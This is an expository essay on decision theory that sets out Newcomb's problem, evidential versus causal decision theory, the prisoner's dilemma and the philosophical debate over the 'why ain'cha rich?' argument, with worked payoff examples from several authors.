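# What counts as success for a rational agent in Newcomb-style and cooperative decision problems

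## Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma and the rules for choosing

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. The usual rule is to pick the option with the highest expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome to the agent by its probability and adding up the results. Philosophers agree on how to do this in most everyday cases, but two respectable methods give opposite advice in a small family of problems where someone has already predicted the agent's choice, or where another agent reasons in much the same way. In these problems, the choice is good evidence of facts it does not cause. Agents who follow one method tend to leave with far less money than agents who follow the other, and philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about what, if anything, that difference shows.

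### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she foresaw one-boxing and left it empty if she foresaw two-boxing. She has since gone away, and the agent knows all of this.

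| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960 and never published it. Benford (2010), who wrote several papers with him, recalls that Newcomb would take only the opaque box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard of the puzzle from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking inside the boxes* (2002). He wrote about it in his dissertation and then in a 1969 article, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", which made it famous. Nozick reported that almost everyone found the answer obvious, but that "these people seem to divide almost evenly on the problem". Professional philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey, with 39.0 percent favouring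 two boxes and 31.2 percent favouring one.

The case for one box starts from the predictor's record. Suppose that, whichever choice the agent makes, the predictor has foreseen it with probability p. The expected winnings are then:

- one box: p × $1,000,000
- two boxes: (1 − p) × $1,001,000 + p × $1,000, which comes to $1,001,000 − p × $1,000,000

One-boxing has the higher conditional expected payoff when p × $2,000,000 exceeds $1,001,000, or when p exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor need only be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, set p at 0.9, which gives $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two. At 0.99, the figures are $990,000 and $11,000.

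In the usual reading, which the rest of the discussion follows, p is the chance that the predictor foresaw an act, given that the agent does it. As Schmidtz and Wright note, following Isaac Levi, this can differ from the share of forecasts that come true. Suppose the predictor forecasts one-boxing for 10 people in 1,000 and two-boxing for the other 990, and is right about nine in ten of each group. Then 108 people one-box (9 from the small group and 99 from the large one), but the predictor foresaw only 9 of those choices. Knowing that the predictor is "right 90 percent of the time" is therefore not enough for the calculation unless one also knows which of the two probabilities the figure describes.

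The case for taking both boxes starts from the fact that the predictor has already acted, so nothing the agent does now can change whether the opaque box contains the million. If the agent's probability that it does is q, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever q is. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the point with a friend who can see inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. Whether the box is empty or full, the friend will advise taking both, because that gets the agent an extra $1,000. The agent knows this advice without hearing it, so the argument doesn't require the friend to exist.

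Making the predictor infallible strengthens the expected-value argument for one-boxing, since the expected payoffs become $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. It doesn't affect the dominance argument for two-boxing, because an agent who takes one box and gets $1,000,000 would still have had $1,000 more by taking both.

### The evidential and the causal formula

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule behind the first sum: choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on one's doing it. The version in Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) was the familiar one when Nozick wrote. In symbols,

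V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

where A is an act, S runs over the possible states of the world, u(A, S) is the value of doing A in state S, and P(S | A) is the probability of S given A, that is, P(S and A) divided by P(A). V measures how welcome it would be to learn that one is going to do A.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule behind the second sum: choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. In the form that David Lewis gave it in 1981,

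U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

where each K is a hypothesis that specifies, for every act open to the agent, what that act would bring about in all the matters that are important to her. The act has no influence on which K is true, so the probabilities carry no condition on A. There are other formulations. Robert Stalnaker proposed in a 1972 letter to Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper worked out in print in 1978, a version that replaces P(S | A) with the probability that S would obtain if the agent were to do A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the main versions agree wherever their background assumptions hold, and they agree on two boxes in Newcomb's problem.

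The second sum also illustrates dominance. One act dominates another when it has the better outcome in every state. If the agent may rely on dominance, the probabilities don't matter, which is why two-boxers are often so sure of themselves. But dominance reasoning can go badly wrong. Suppose a student reasons that she will either pass the exam or fail it, that an evening without study is more fun in both cases, and that she should therefore not study. Schwarz assigns passing a utility of 1 if she studies and 5 if she doesn't, and failing a utility of −8 if she studies and −2 if she doesn't. Not studying is better whether she passes or fails. Yet she has a 90 percent chance of passing if she studies and a 20 percent chance if she doesn't, so studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has one of −0.6. Her mistake was to treat passing and failing as fixed when they depend on what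 she does.

So dominance reasoning is safe only when the states are independent of the acts, and followers of EDT and CDT disagree about what "independent" means. Followers of EDT require probabilistic independence, meaning that the act doesn't change the probability of the state, P(S | A) = P(S). Followers of CDT require causal independence, meaning that the act has no influence on whether the state obtains. In the student's case neither kind of independence holds, and both camps tell her to study. In Newcomb's problem, whether the predictor foresaw one-boxing is causally independent of the agent's present choice but far from probabilistically independent of it. One-boxers therefore think two-boxers are repeating the student's error, while two-boxers think causal independence makes their use of dominance sound.

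The same disagreement applies to how the table should be drawn. Schmidtz and Wright redraw it with the columns "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken". Taking one box then pays $1,000,000 or $0, and taking two pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, so neither act dominates. These columns pass the evidential test, because the predictor's chance of being right is p whatever the agent does. They fail the causal test, because the forecast has already been made and the agent's choice determines whether it was correct. Each side can draw a table that makes its own answer look inevitable, so the tables cannot settle the dispute.

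CDT's answer depends heavily on the stipulation that the choice has no influence on the contents. Suppose the agent gives some probability c to a hidden mechanism by which one-boxing fills the opaque box and two-boxing empties it. CDT then favours one-boxing as soon as c exceeds 0.001, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of controlling a million is worth the thousand in the transparent box. Schmidtz and Wright take both boxes if they know that their choice has no causal bearing on the contents, and only the opaque one if they cannot rule such an influence out. Few people who imagine the problem are certain that there is no influence. Their doubt may explain part of the appeal of one-boxing, but it does not change CDT's answer to the problem as stated.

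### When the evidence misleads

Nozick used an example to show why someone might discount a probability as strong as the predictor's. A man, called Joe in Schmidtz and Wright's retelling, knows that his father was either Stu or Tom. Stu died of a heritable disease that goes with a genetic leaning towards academic life. Joe would like to be an academic, but becoming an athlete would be evidence that Tom was his father and that Joe is safe from the disease. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career for that reason, since nothing Joe does can change who his father was.

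The standard case of this kind is the smoking lesion. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause lung cancer, but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and, nearly always, the cancer. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) uses the same stakes as Newcomb's problem, so that smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. A follower of EDT refrains if smoking would raise her probability of cancer by more than 0.001, even though it would do so only as evidence. A follower of CDT smokes, because smoking adds $1,000 whether or not she has the lesion. If the lesion is equally common in the two groups, followers of CDT come out $1,000 ahead on average, whereas followers of EDT come out ahead in Newcomb's problem.

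Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence". The lesion works by producing a desire to smoke, and an agent can notice her own desires. Once she has felt the craving, lighting the cigarette is no further evidence about the lesion, so the two conditional probabilities become equal and EDT permits her to smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the defence can also yield a version of EDT that two-boxes, which is a drawback for anyone drawn to EDT because it wins the million. They want an agent who one-boxes and smokes, so they propose a third rule, functional decision theory (FDT), on which an agent chooses as if fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it.

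### The prisoner's dilemma

A similar conflict arises between two ordinary people, without a science-fiction predictor or lesion. The police hold two partners in crime in separate cells and invite each to testify against the other. Each can cooperate with his partner by staying silent or defect by testifying. They choose once, without communicating, and each cares only about his own payoff. The table below gives the payoffs to the player who chooses the row, and the other player faces the same table.

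| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defection dominates because a player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who both follow this reasoning get 1 each, but they would have gotten 3 each if both had cooperated.

The players meet only once, which removes one reason a follower of CDT might have to cooperate. In a repeated game, a player can answer a defection in one round with a defection in the next, so cooperating now may cause the other player to cooperate later.

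In a prisoner's dilemma, one player's choice can be evidence of the other's without causing it. If the players are psychological twins, who think alike and know it, a player who cooperates has strong grounds to expect that the other is cooperating too. Gibbard and Harper (1978) and Lewis (1979) observed that each twin then faces a Newcomb problem, with the other's choice in place of the prediction. A follower of CDT defects against her twin for the same reason that she takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A follower of EDT cooperates if she is confident enough that they think alike.

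### Act, disposition, decision rule and policy

When someone calls one-boxing or cooperating rational, it is often unclear whether they are praising an act, a disposition, a policy or a decision rule. Suppose Anna has borrowed a ladder from a neighbour. Carrying it back on Sunday evening is an act, a single choice made in one situation with the information she has at the time. Her reliability with borrowed things is a disposition, a standing tendency to choose in a certain way, and the neighbour may have lent her the ladder because he had noticed it. On Friday she may also have settled on a policy, a plan that assigns an act to every situation she might meet: return the ladder on Sunday if it is dry, on Monday if it rains, and at once if he asks for it. Her decision rule is more general than any of these, because it is the method she uses to pick an act in every problem, not just this one.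 CDT and EDT are decision rules. So is the silly rule of always taking the option that comes first in the alphabet, an example from Yudkowsky and Soares.

An act can be rational even when the disposition behind it is not. Suppose Anna borrows a ladder from her neighbour, who then moves abroad and forgets about it. Keeping the ladder may serve her interests best, at least if she cares only about material gain. But he would never have lent it if he had seen that she was disposed to keep things whenever she could. Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) can treat Newcomb's problem in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes her prediction, but irrational to one-box when the time comes to choose. This combination will seem odd to anyone who judges agents by their dispositions,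 though someone who judges single acts may find nothing wrong with it.

The payoffs do not settle which of these to judge. Most one-boxers leave with a million and most two-boxers with a thousand. According to the "why ain'cha rich?" argument, this proves that CDT is mistaken. A two-boxer can accept these figures and still deny that the agent who ends up better off has therefore chosen better.

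## Whether the richer agent chose better

One-boxers used to taunt David Lewis and other two-boxers by asking why they weren't rich if they were so smart. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis (1981) reluctantly concluded that two-boxers had no answer that one-boxers would have to accept. The taunt has since become the best-known argument for EDT. It is appealing because the agent in Newcomb's problem wants money, and a rule that predictably leaves her with less of it looks like a bad rule.

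### From average returns to a verdict

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, defend a careful version of the argument. In the wording that Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes from them, slightly shortened here, it runs:

1. In Newcomb problems, the average return to one-boxing is higher than the average return to two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
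3. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. CDT therefore commits anyone who faces Newcomb's problem to the foreseeably worse option.
5. It is therefore rational to one-box, and CDT is mistaken.

Almost nobody disputes the first two steps, because anyone who understands the problem can work out the averages without running an experiment.

The word "worse" in step 4 is ambiguous. The averages compare two groups of people, and a two-boxer can agree that her group is poorer and still deny, on grounds of dominance, that two-boxing is worse for her. She can accept step 4 and reject step 5 if "worse" means "typical of the poorer group", but she will reject step 4 if it means "worse for the person choosing". Most critics of the argument take one of these two positions.

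A one-boxer might try to link being richer to choosing rationally with the principle that an option is rational if and only if it has the highest expected return. But Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, points out that "expected return" here means expected utility conditional on the act, so the principle restates EDT. He thinks the argument does better as an inference to the best explanation. Followers of EDT are richer on average, and the best explanation is supposed to be that they choose rationally while followers of CDT do not, so a critic has to find a better one.

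### When the predictor pays for irrationality

Gibbard and Harper had offered one in 1978. They took the only lesson of Newcomb's problem to be that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and pays well for predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Lewis agreed that the riches "were reserved for the irrational", but he preferred to call the money a "pre-reward", because it is in the box before the agent chooses and her choice doesn't cause it to be there. All three accept the averages and accept that anyone can foresee them, but they reject the inference to step 5, from being foreseeably poorer to having chosen badly.

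A one-boxer will object that this reply assumes one-boxing is irrational. Lewis therefore asked whether only two-boxers should accept the moral or whether both sides should. Both sides should accept it if a predictor could make the irrational rich and leave the rational poor under any account of rationality, because one-boxers would then have to admit that the same thing could happen to them.

So he imagined that the predictor changes her rule. She used to leave a million when she foresaw the choice that is irrational by CDT's standard. She now announces that she will leave it only when she foresees the choice that is irrational by EDT's standard, whichever that is, and will leave nothing if neither choice is irrational by that standard. She is as accurate as before, and the agent knows it.

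Lewis proved that there can be no such problem. Let a be the agent's probability that the million is there given that she takes one box, and b her probability that it is there given that she takes both. For a follower of EDT, one-boxing is worth a × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth b × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Which is better depends on whether a is larger than b + 0.001, and there are three cases:

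- **a is less than b + 0.001.** One-boxing is irrational by EDT, so the predictor leaves the million for people she expects to one-box. But then a is close to 1 and b is close to 0, so a is not less than b + 0.001.
- **a equals b + 0.001.** The options tie and neither is irrational, so the predictor never leaves a million. But then a and b are both practically zero, two-boxing is ahead by $1,000, and there is no tie.
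- **a is greater than b + 0.001.** Two-boxing is irrational by EDT, so the predictor leaves the million for people she expects to two-box. But then a is close to 0 and b is close to 1, so a is not greater than b + 0.001.

EDT ranks acts by how good the news of doing them would be. A credible promise to pre-reward an act makes doing it good news, so the act is rational by EDT.

Some people who discussed the proof with Lewis thought the first case could avoid contradiction. They imagined an agent who reasons that she will do whatever EDT recommends, that there is almost certainly no million for her, and that she may as well take both boxes and get her thousand. Because she is certain that she won't one-box, the probability of a million given that she does is undefined (calculating it would require dividing by zero), so no contradiction follows. Lewis answered that someone who is certain what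 she will do has stopped deliberating. If she is still deliberating, she must be unsure of something, most plausibly which standard of rationality she will live up to. This answer applies only to the act she is now considering. She can still be confident about what she will choose later, and some of the cases below depend on that.

Lewis called the result a standoff. Two-boxers can consistently say that the one-boxers' millions prove nothing. One-boxers can consistently disagree, because a follower of EDT can never be sure, when she chooses, that only the irrational choice comes with a large reward set in advance. She could be surprised to miss out, but two-boxers in Newcomb's problem expect to miss out. Lewis still favored taking both boxes, but he conceded that Gibbard and Harper's moral would not persuade anyone who did not already accept CDT.

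### What each agent could have taken

Two-boxers also reply that the million was never available to them. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post on Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, compares the options each agent had. An agent who one-boxed and won $1,000,000 could have taken $1,001,000 instead, whereas an agent who two-boxed and left with $1,000 would have got nothing by one-boxing.

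He then imagines giving a dinner for decision theorists. Guests who have endorsed CDT may choose from a five-star menu, while guests who have endorsed EDT may choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT guests eat better, but nobody would take this as evidence for CDT. Similarly, most people who fly first class are rich, but that is no reason to buy a first-class ticket.

According to Schwarz, Ahmed agrees that two-boxing is best given the agent's situation when she chooses, but thinks this "looks beside the point". People who consider what would happen if they acted otherwise keep ending up poorer than people who ignore it, and Ahmed regards that as overwhelming evidence against considering it. Schwarz grants that an agent who could choose her disposition before the prediction should choose to ignore what would happen if she acted otherwise, but the agent in Newcomb's problem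 doesn't have that choice.

Wells makes the same reply with a case closer to Newcomb's problem. In Bluecomb, the boxes are as before, but an observer fills the opaque one if she judges that the agent has blue eyes and leaves it empty otherwise. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month, and Green, who has green eyes, takes both. Blue normally makes $1,000,000 a month and Green $1,000, and the difference comes from their eye colour. Blue forgoes $1,000 every month by taking only one box, while Green could not have done better than she did.

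To apply this to Newcomb's problem, Wells supposes that the predictor uses a brain scan and predicts one-boxing when the scan shows a certain neural property. One-boxers tend to have the property and two-boxers tend not to. People with it usually find a million waiting for them, and people without it usually don't. Wells accepts that one-boxers are richer on average, but he thinks the property explains this better than their rationality does.

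A one-boxer can point out, though, that Green knows her eye colour before she chooses, so her choice gives her no evidence about what is in the box. EDT would therefore have her take both boxes too, as Wells notes. An agent in Newcomb's problem doesn't already know the result of the scan, and her choice gives her evidence of it. Bluecomb shows that unequal opportunity can produce a gap in wealth between good and bad choosers, but a one-boxer can still deny that the million is an opportunity entirely separate from her choice.

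What counts as an opportunity is open to dispute. In a "Frankfurt case", named after Harry Frankfurt, someone would make an agent choose a certain way if she were about to choose differently, but never has to, because she chooses that way on her own. Philosophers who use such cases typically claim that she had no opportunity to do otherwise. In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this claim cannot also excuse two-boxers by saying they had no opportunity to make more than a thousand. His argument does not rule out this excuse for two-boxers who reject the claim.

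### Bets on the Yankees

If followers of EDT predictably did worse somewhere, two-boxers could return the taunt. Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, proposed a case of this kind. The Yankees and the Red Sox play a long series, and the Yankees win 90 percent of the games. Before each game, the agent must make one of two bets:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
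| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor of the games and her decisions tells her whether she will win or lose her bet. If she will win, betting on the Red Sox gains her $2 and betting on the Yankees gains her $1. If she will lose, betting on the Red Sox costs her $1 and betting on the Yankees costs her $2. A follower of EDT therefore bets on the Red Sox whatever she hears, and loses an average of 70 cents a game. A follower of CDT reasons that her bet has no effect on the game, so she bets on the Yankees, who win 90 percent of the time, and gains an average of 70 cents.

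Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent, for reasons they take from Michael Dummett's discussion of what it would be to believe in backwards causation. They also object that it averages over the wrong population of acts, which the figures above help to explain. Among people who hear that they will win, those who back the Red Sox do better, and the same is true among people who hear that they will lose. Those who back the Yankees do better overall only because they hear nine times in ten that they will win, while those who back the Red Sox hear this one time in ten.

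Wells would like to see EDT refuted, but he agrees that this example doesn't do it. EDT recommends whichever bet the agent expects to do better at the time, which is the Yankees before the predictor speaks and the Red Sox afterward. Followers of EDT seem to do foreseeably worse only if one judges the later advice by the earlier expectation. The objectors therefore deny that any true version of steps 1 to 3 counts against EDT.

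CDT also has a difficulty here. In a footnote, Arntzenius assumes that a CDT agent has no beliefs about which bet she will make. Suppose instead that she knows her own habits, expects to bet on the Yankees, and hears that she will lose. She can infer that the Yankees will lose, which makes the Red Sox the better bet. But once she expects to bet on the Red Sox, the same reasoning sends her back to the Yankees. She can't count on always backing the Yankees, so she can't count on the 70 cents either. Wells adds that if both agents could pay a small fee to silence the predictor for the whole series, both would pay it and end up equally well off.

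### Wells's box, coin and light

Wells designed his own case to avoid both difficulties. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The agent gets the box whether or not they pay $3,000 for it. Agents who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, while those who pay lose $2,000 on average. Everyone has the same chance of a cheque, so the payers' losses can't be due to a lack of opportunity. Wells thinks the richer agents in a problem like this are richer because they choose better.

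He then adds a predictor and a light. Once the coin has settled what is in the box, the predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy it and sets the light as follows:

| | Predictor foresaw taking it for free | Predictor foresaw buying |
|---|---|---|
| Box holds the cheque | Light on | Coin toss decides |
| Box holds the invoice | Coin toss decides | Light off |

The agent can look at the light for free before she decides about the box, or pay $2,000 to decide without looking.

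Suppose the predictor is perfect and an agent, whom Wells calls Eva, follows EDT. If she sees the light on, buying the box would be evidence that the predictor foresaw it, and in that case the light is on only if the box holds the cheque. She would therefore be certain to gain $3,000 by buying. Taking the box for free would leave a one-in-three chance of the invoice and an average gain of about $2,667. If she sees the light off, taking the box for free means a certain loss of $4,000, while buying leaves a one-in-three chance of the cheque and an average loss of about $3,667. Eva will therefore buy the box whether the light is on or off.

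Eva knows this about herself before she looks. At that point the chance of a cheque is one half whatever she later chooses, so she expects to lose $2,000 if she ends up buying the box. She expects to lose only $1,000 if she pays the $2,000 fee and then takes the box for free, so she pays the fee. Casey, who follows CDT, reasons that paying $3,000 for a box she can have for nothing leaves her $3,000 worse off whatever is inside. She takes it for free whether the light is on or off, and has no reason to pay the fee. On average, Casey gains $1,000 a month and Eva loses $1,000. The result is the same with a predictor who is 99 percent reliable.

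Eva would also pay to avoid information in a simpler problem. Suppose she will see inside Newcomb's opaque box before choosing unless she pays not to. Once she has seen the contents she will take both boxes, so with a 90 percent reliable predictor she would pay up to $799,000 not to look. She would normally still finish richer than Casey, because the predictor fills the box for people like her. In the problem with the light, however, a coin toss determines whether the box is filled before the predictor acts. Wells taunts one-boxers with "when it's fair, why ya poor?" and concludes that this problem gives two-boxers a sound argument of the same kind that one-boxers had used against them.

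An evidentialist might object that Eva loses money only because she cannot commit in advance to a later act. If she could commit to skipping the fee and taking the box for free, EDT would recommend doing so, and she would do as well as Casey. Wells replies that Casey cannot commit in advance either, so this inability cannot explain why only Eva loses money.

Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which followers of EDT do worse than followers of CDT despite equal opportunities. He argues that Wells's example can be read as four different problems, and that in each of them followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT, though typically with better opportunities. He also offers a case in which followers of CDT have the same opportunities as followers of EDT and end up poorer. As Weatherson reports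 the central complaint, Eva and Casey have different evidence about something that matters when they decide about the fee, because Eva knows that she will follow EDT at the second stage and Casey knows that she will follow CDT.

The light produces the same reversal as the predictor's message about the baseball bets. Among people who see it on, buyers average $3,000 and those who take the box for free average about $2,667. Among people who see it off, buyers lose less. Those who take the box for free still do better overall, because they see the light on three times in four, compared with once in four for buyers. An evidentialist can say that, at the second stage, buyers do better than anyone else with the same information. But Eva never reaches the second stage. The case improves on the baseball bets because she pays $2,000 before either agent has seen anything.

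Weatherson doubts that the complaint about evidence can help EDT. In Newcomb's problem, followers of CDT believe that their opaque box is empty, and followers of EDT believe that theirs is full. If a difference in what agents expect of themselves makes a comparison unfair, then the original argument for one-boxing is unfair too. An evidentialist might reply that two agents can begin Newcomb's problem with the same beliefs and come to differ only as they decide, whereas Eva and Casey disagree about the second stage from the start. That may save the complaint, but only for agents who begin without knowing which rule they will follow, and committed one-boxers and two-boxers usually do know.

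### Wealth held and wealth created

The dispute so far has been about which agents to compare. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* changes what the comparison measures. It presents the debate as a conversation between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes. Erica thinks an agent chooses rationally if nobody facing the same choice would expect to make more money over many repetitions.

Chloe first tries to equalise opportunities by asking whether the alternative would have paid more in the series of repetitions that the agent herself can expect. Two-boxing passes this test and one-boxing fails it. But Erica reminds her of a game with two doors, in which the predictor puts $100 behind the door she expects the player not to open, and is right 80 percent of the time. Whichever door a player chooses, she averages $20 and would have averaged $80 with the other, so both choices fail Chloe's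 test.

Chloe then tries to compare strategies that pick each door some of the time, but no adjustment makes the comparison work. The share of games with the money behind the black door, together with the predictor's 80 percent accuracy, determines how often the player picks black. A player with a different strategy could face the same series of games only if the predictor were less accurate about her. Chloe could pretend that no player is predictable, but she would then learn how unpredictable people fare, when she herself is predictable.

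Chloe gives up on equalising and lets each player keep the series of games that player can expect. She now compares how much wealth each player's choices created, which is the average amount a choice brings in minus the amount the alternative would have brought in over the same series. She wants a measure that can distinguish a good investor who started with nothing from someone who inherited a fortune and invested it badly, even though the heir may still be richer.

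She also applies it to a third game, which has two envelopes. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor predicted that the player would take Y, and nothing otherwise. The predictor is right 90 percent of the time, here and in Newcomb's problem.

| Game and choice | Average wealth held | Average wealth created |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, one box | $900,000 | −$1,000 |
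| Newcomb's problem, two boxes | $101,000 | +$1,000 |
| Doors, either door | $20 | −$60 |
| Envelopes, take X | $10 | −$10 |
| Envelopes, take Y | $20 | −$70 |

Chloe calls a choice irrational if the alternative does better in the last column. This solves the problem with the doors, because both lose $60, so she can permit either.

Erica asks why they shouldn't just compare how much each player's fortune grew during the game. Chloe replies with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor pays the million into the player's bank account the day before, and the player then decides only whether to take the other thousand. Erica's fortune would not grow during this game and Chloe's would grow by $1,000, although this version and the original seem alike in every way that matters.

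Under the proposal, Chloe has to take X in the envelopes case, even though people who take X average $10 and people who take Y average $20. She accepts this. She concedes Erica's claims about average returns in steps 1 to 3 and gives up the assumption that a rational agent maximises average returns. Erica is not persuaded. She agrees that leaving the thousand behind didn't cause the million to be there, but she thinks she can take the credit because it was evidence that the million was there. So they are back to disagreeing about EDT and CDT.

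Weatherson uses Gallow's theory to show how erratic the "why ain'cha rich?" argument can be. A fair coin lands and only the Chooser sees it. The Chooser announces "Up" or "Down", and a Demon then guesses how the coin landed. The Demon has already predicted, almost infallibly, the Chooser's whole plan for heads and tails, and wants only to guess right. If the announcement tells him nothing or surprises him, he guesses at random. The Chooser's payoffs, in units of utility, are:

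| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

Everyone goes Up on heads. On tails, the choice depends on what the Demon predicted:

| On tails | Demon predicted Up on tails | Demon predicted Down on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 34 | 40 |
| Down | 22 | 44 |

A follower of EDT compares the payoffs when the prediction is right, 34 for Up and 44 for Down, and goes Down. Two-boxers disagree about problems like this one, in which the better option depends on the prediction, and Weatherson counts four different verdicts among them. A follower of Gallow's theory goes Up, which in Chloe's terms creates 12 (34 instead of 22), whereas Down creates 4 (44 instead of 40).

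The follower of EDT reveals to the Demon how the coin landed every time she announces her choice. She gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, so over many games she averages 42. The follower of Gallow's theory always announces Up, so the Demon learns nothing about the coin, and she averages 127. By the reasoning of steps 1 to 5, EDT would be mistaken. The two agents have the same beliefs about the game so far when they choose differently, so an evidentialist cannot complain, as Ahmed did about Wells's case, that they began with different evidence.

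Replacing the payoff of 400 with another positive number x changes neither agent's choices, and the follower of Gallow's theory then averages (108 + x)/4. She is ahead when x is more than 60 and behind when it is less. But x can be paid only if the coin lands heads, and the agents choose differently only if it lands tails, when neither has any reason to consider x. Which of them ends up richer therefore depends on a number that is irrelevant to the choice on which they disagree. Weatherson concludes that such comparisons measure which theory it would have been best to adopt at the start, which is an odd test for theories that judge a choice by what can still follow from it. He is not arguing that EDT is false, but an evidentialist who rejects the test here is not entitled to step 5 in Newcomb's problem. He leaves open whether people who don't judge choices only by what can still follow from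 them, including some defenders of FDT, can consistently use the argument from wealth.

### Who faces the same choice

An evidentialist could try to narrow the test to people who have the same information when they choose. Among Choosers who have seen tails, those who go Down average 44 and those who go Up average 34, so EDT does better on this test. Schwarz attributes this approach to Ahmed, who defends EDT against the baseball bets by counting an outcome as foreseeable only if the agent can foresee it from the evidence she has when she chooses. Schwarz objects that if we then use ordinary conditional probabilities to work out what is foreseeable, we are just checking whether a decision rule agrees with EDT.

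Schwarz's own method is to compare only people for whom everything outside their control is the same. In Newcomb's problem, this means holding the contents of the opaque box fixed, so two-boxers do $1,000 better. Defenders of FDT need yet another method, because they want to treat two agents as facing the same choice even when both boxes are transparent and the agents see different contents. Schwarz admits that he has no argument for his method that doesn't presuppose his view of rational choice. He thinks Ahmed and the defenders of FDT have none either, and that "why ain'cha rich?" arguments between decision rules therefore always beg the question.

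Adam Bales reached a similar conclusion in 2018 by asking when a comparison between agents is fair. Suppose people with black hair get $1,000,000 for pressing a button marked "black", people with blonde hair get $100 for pressing one marked "blonde", and anyone who presses the wrong button gets nothing. If 99 percent of each group press the right button, those who press "black" average $990,000 and those who press "blonde" average $99. Yet it would be absurd to tell a blonde person to press "black". Bales suggests that success reflects rationality only when the agents' circumstances are alike except for their decisions and what those decisions make a difference to.

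Both sides can accept this condition, but they will apply it differently. If making a difference means causing, then the contents of the opaque box are part of the agent's circumstances, and comparing one-boxers with two-boxers is unfair. If it means providing evidence, then the decision does make a difference to the contents, and the comparison may be fair. Bales accepts that one-boxers are foreseeably richer, but he denies that anyone can infer step 5 from this without first rejecting the causal reading, which amounts to rejecting CDT.

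He says the same of a case that Hare and Hedden published in 2016 to break the deadlock. A perfect predictor fills three crates according to which one he expects the agent to take. Crate B is never worse than crate A, and it is better if the predictor foresaw A, so a follower of CDT knows that she won't take A. She then knows that the predictor didn't foresee A, which makes crate C better than B by the same reasoning. She takes C and gets nothing, while people who take A get a million. Hare and Hedden argued that this case is different because nothing favours C. With the contents held fixed, all three crates are empty, so C does no better than A. Bales replied that on the causal reading it does no worse either. To show that she chose badly, one would still have to count the million that other people found in crate A, and followers of CDT have already given their reasons for not counting it.

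## Whether any measure of winning is neutral

One way to avoid arguing about which comparisons are fair might be to count only the money each agent ends up with. Yudkowsky (2008) made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, with the slogan "Rational agents should WIN." He wanted to find what the agents who leave with the most money have in common and use that to determine what counts as reasonable, whereas philosophers usually decide what is reasonable first and then ask whether reasonable agents end up rich.

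Winning here means getting whatever one values, which may include other people's happiness or the state of the world in a million years. An agent may not change her values to make her decision rule look better, for instance by deciding that she prefers $1,000 to $1,000,000. A rule counts as losing only if its followers do worse because of the choices they make. Yudkowsky would not blame anyone for losing to a superhuman being who rewards people born with a particular gene, or people who write out their options in English and take the last one alphabetically. He thinks Newcomb's predictor is different because she pays everyone she expects to take one box, whatever their reasoning.

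This puts Yudkowsky at odds with James Joyce, who defended CDT in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). In Joyce's version of the problem, as in Chloe's, any million is already in the agent's bank account. Rachel takes the extra thousand, while Irene refuses it and is rich. Joyce accepts that Rachel may wish she were more like Irene, but he says she is wishing for Irene's options, not approving of her choice. Yudkowsky replies that Rachel envies only Irene's choice, since the predictor considers nothing else about Irene. He thinks a rational person should never envy a mere choice that she could make herself.

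Rachel can answer that she envies only the bank balance, and would rather have it and take the thousand too. Yudkowsky can reply that hardly anyone gets both, because the balance is correlated with the choice. This is the same point Erica and Chloe could not settle.

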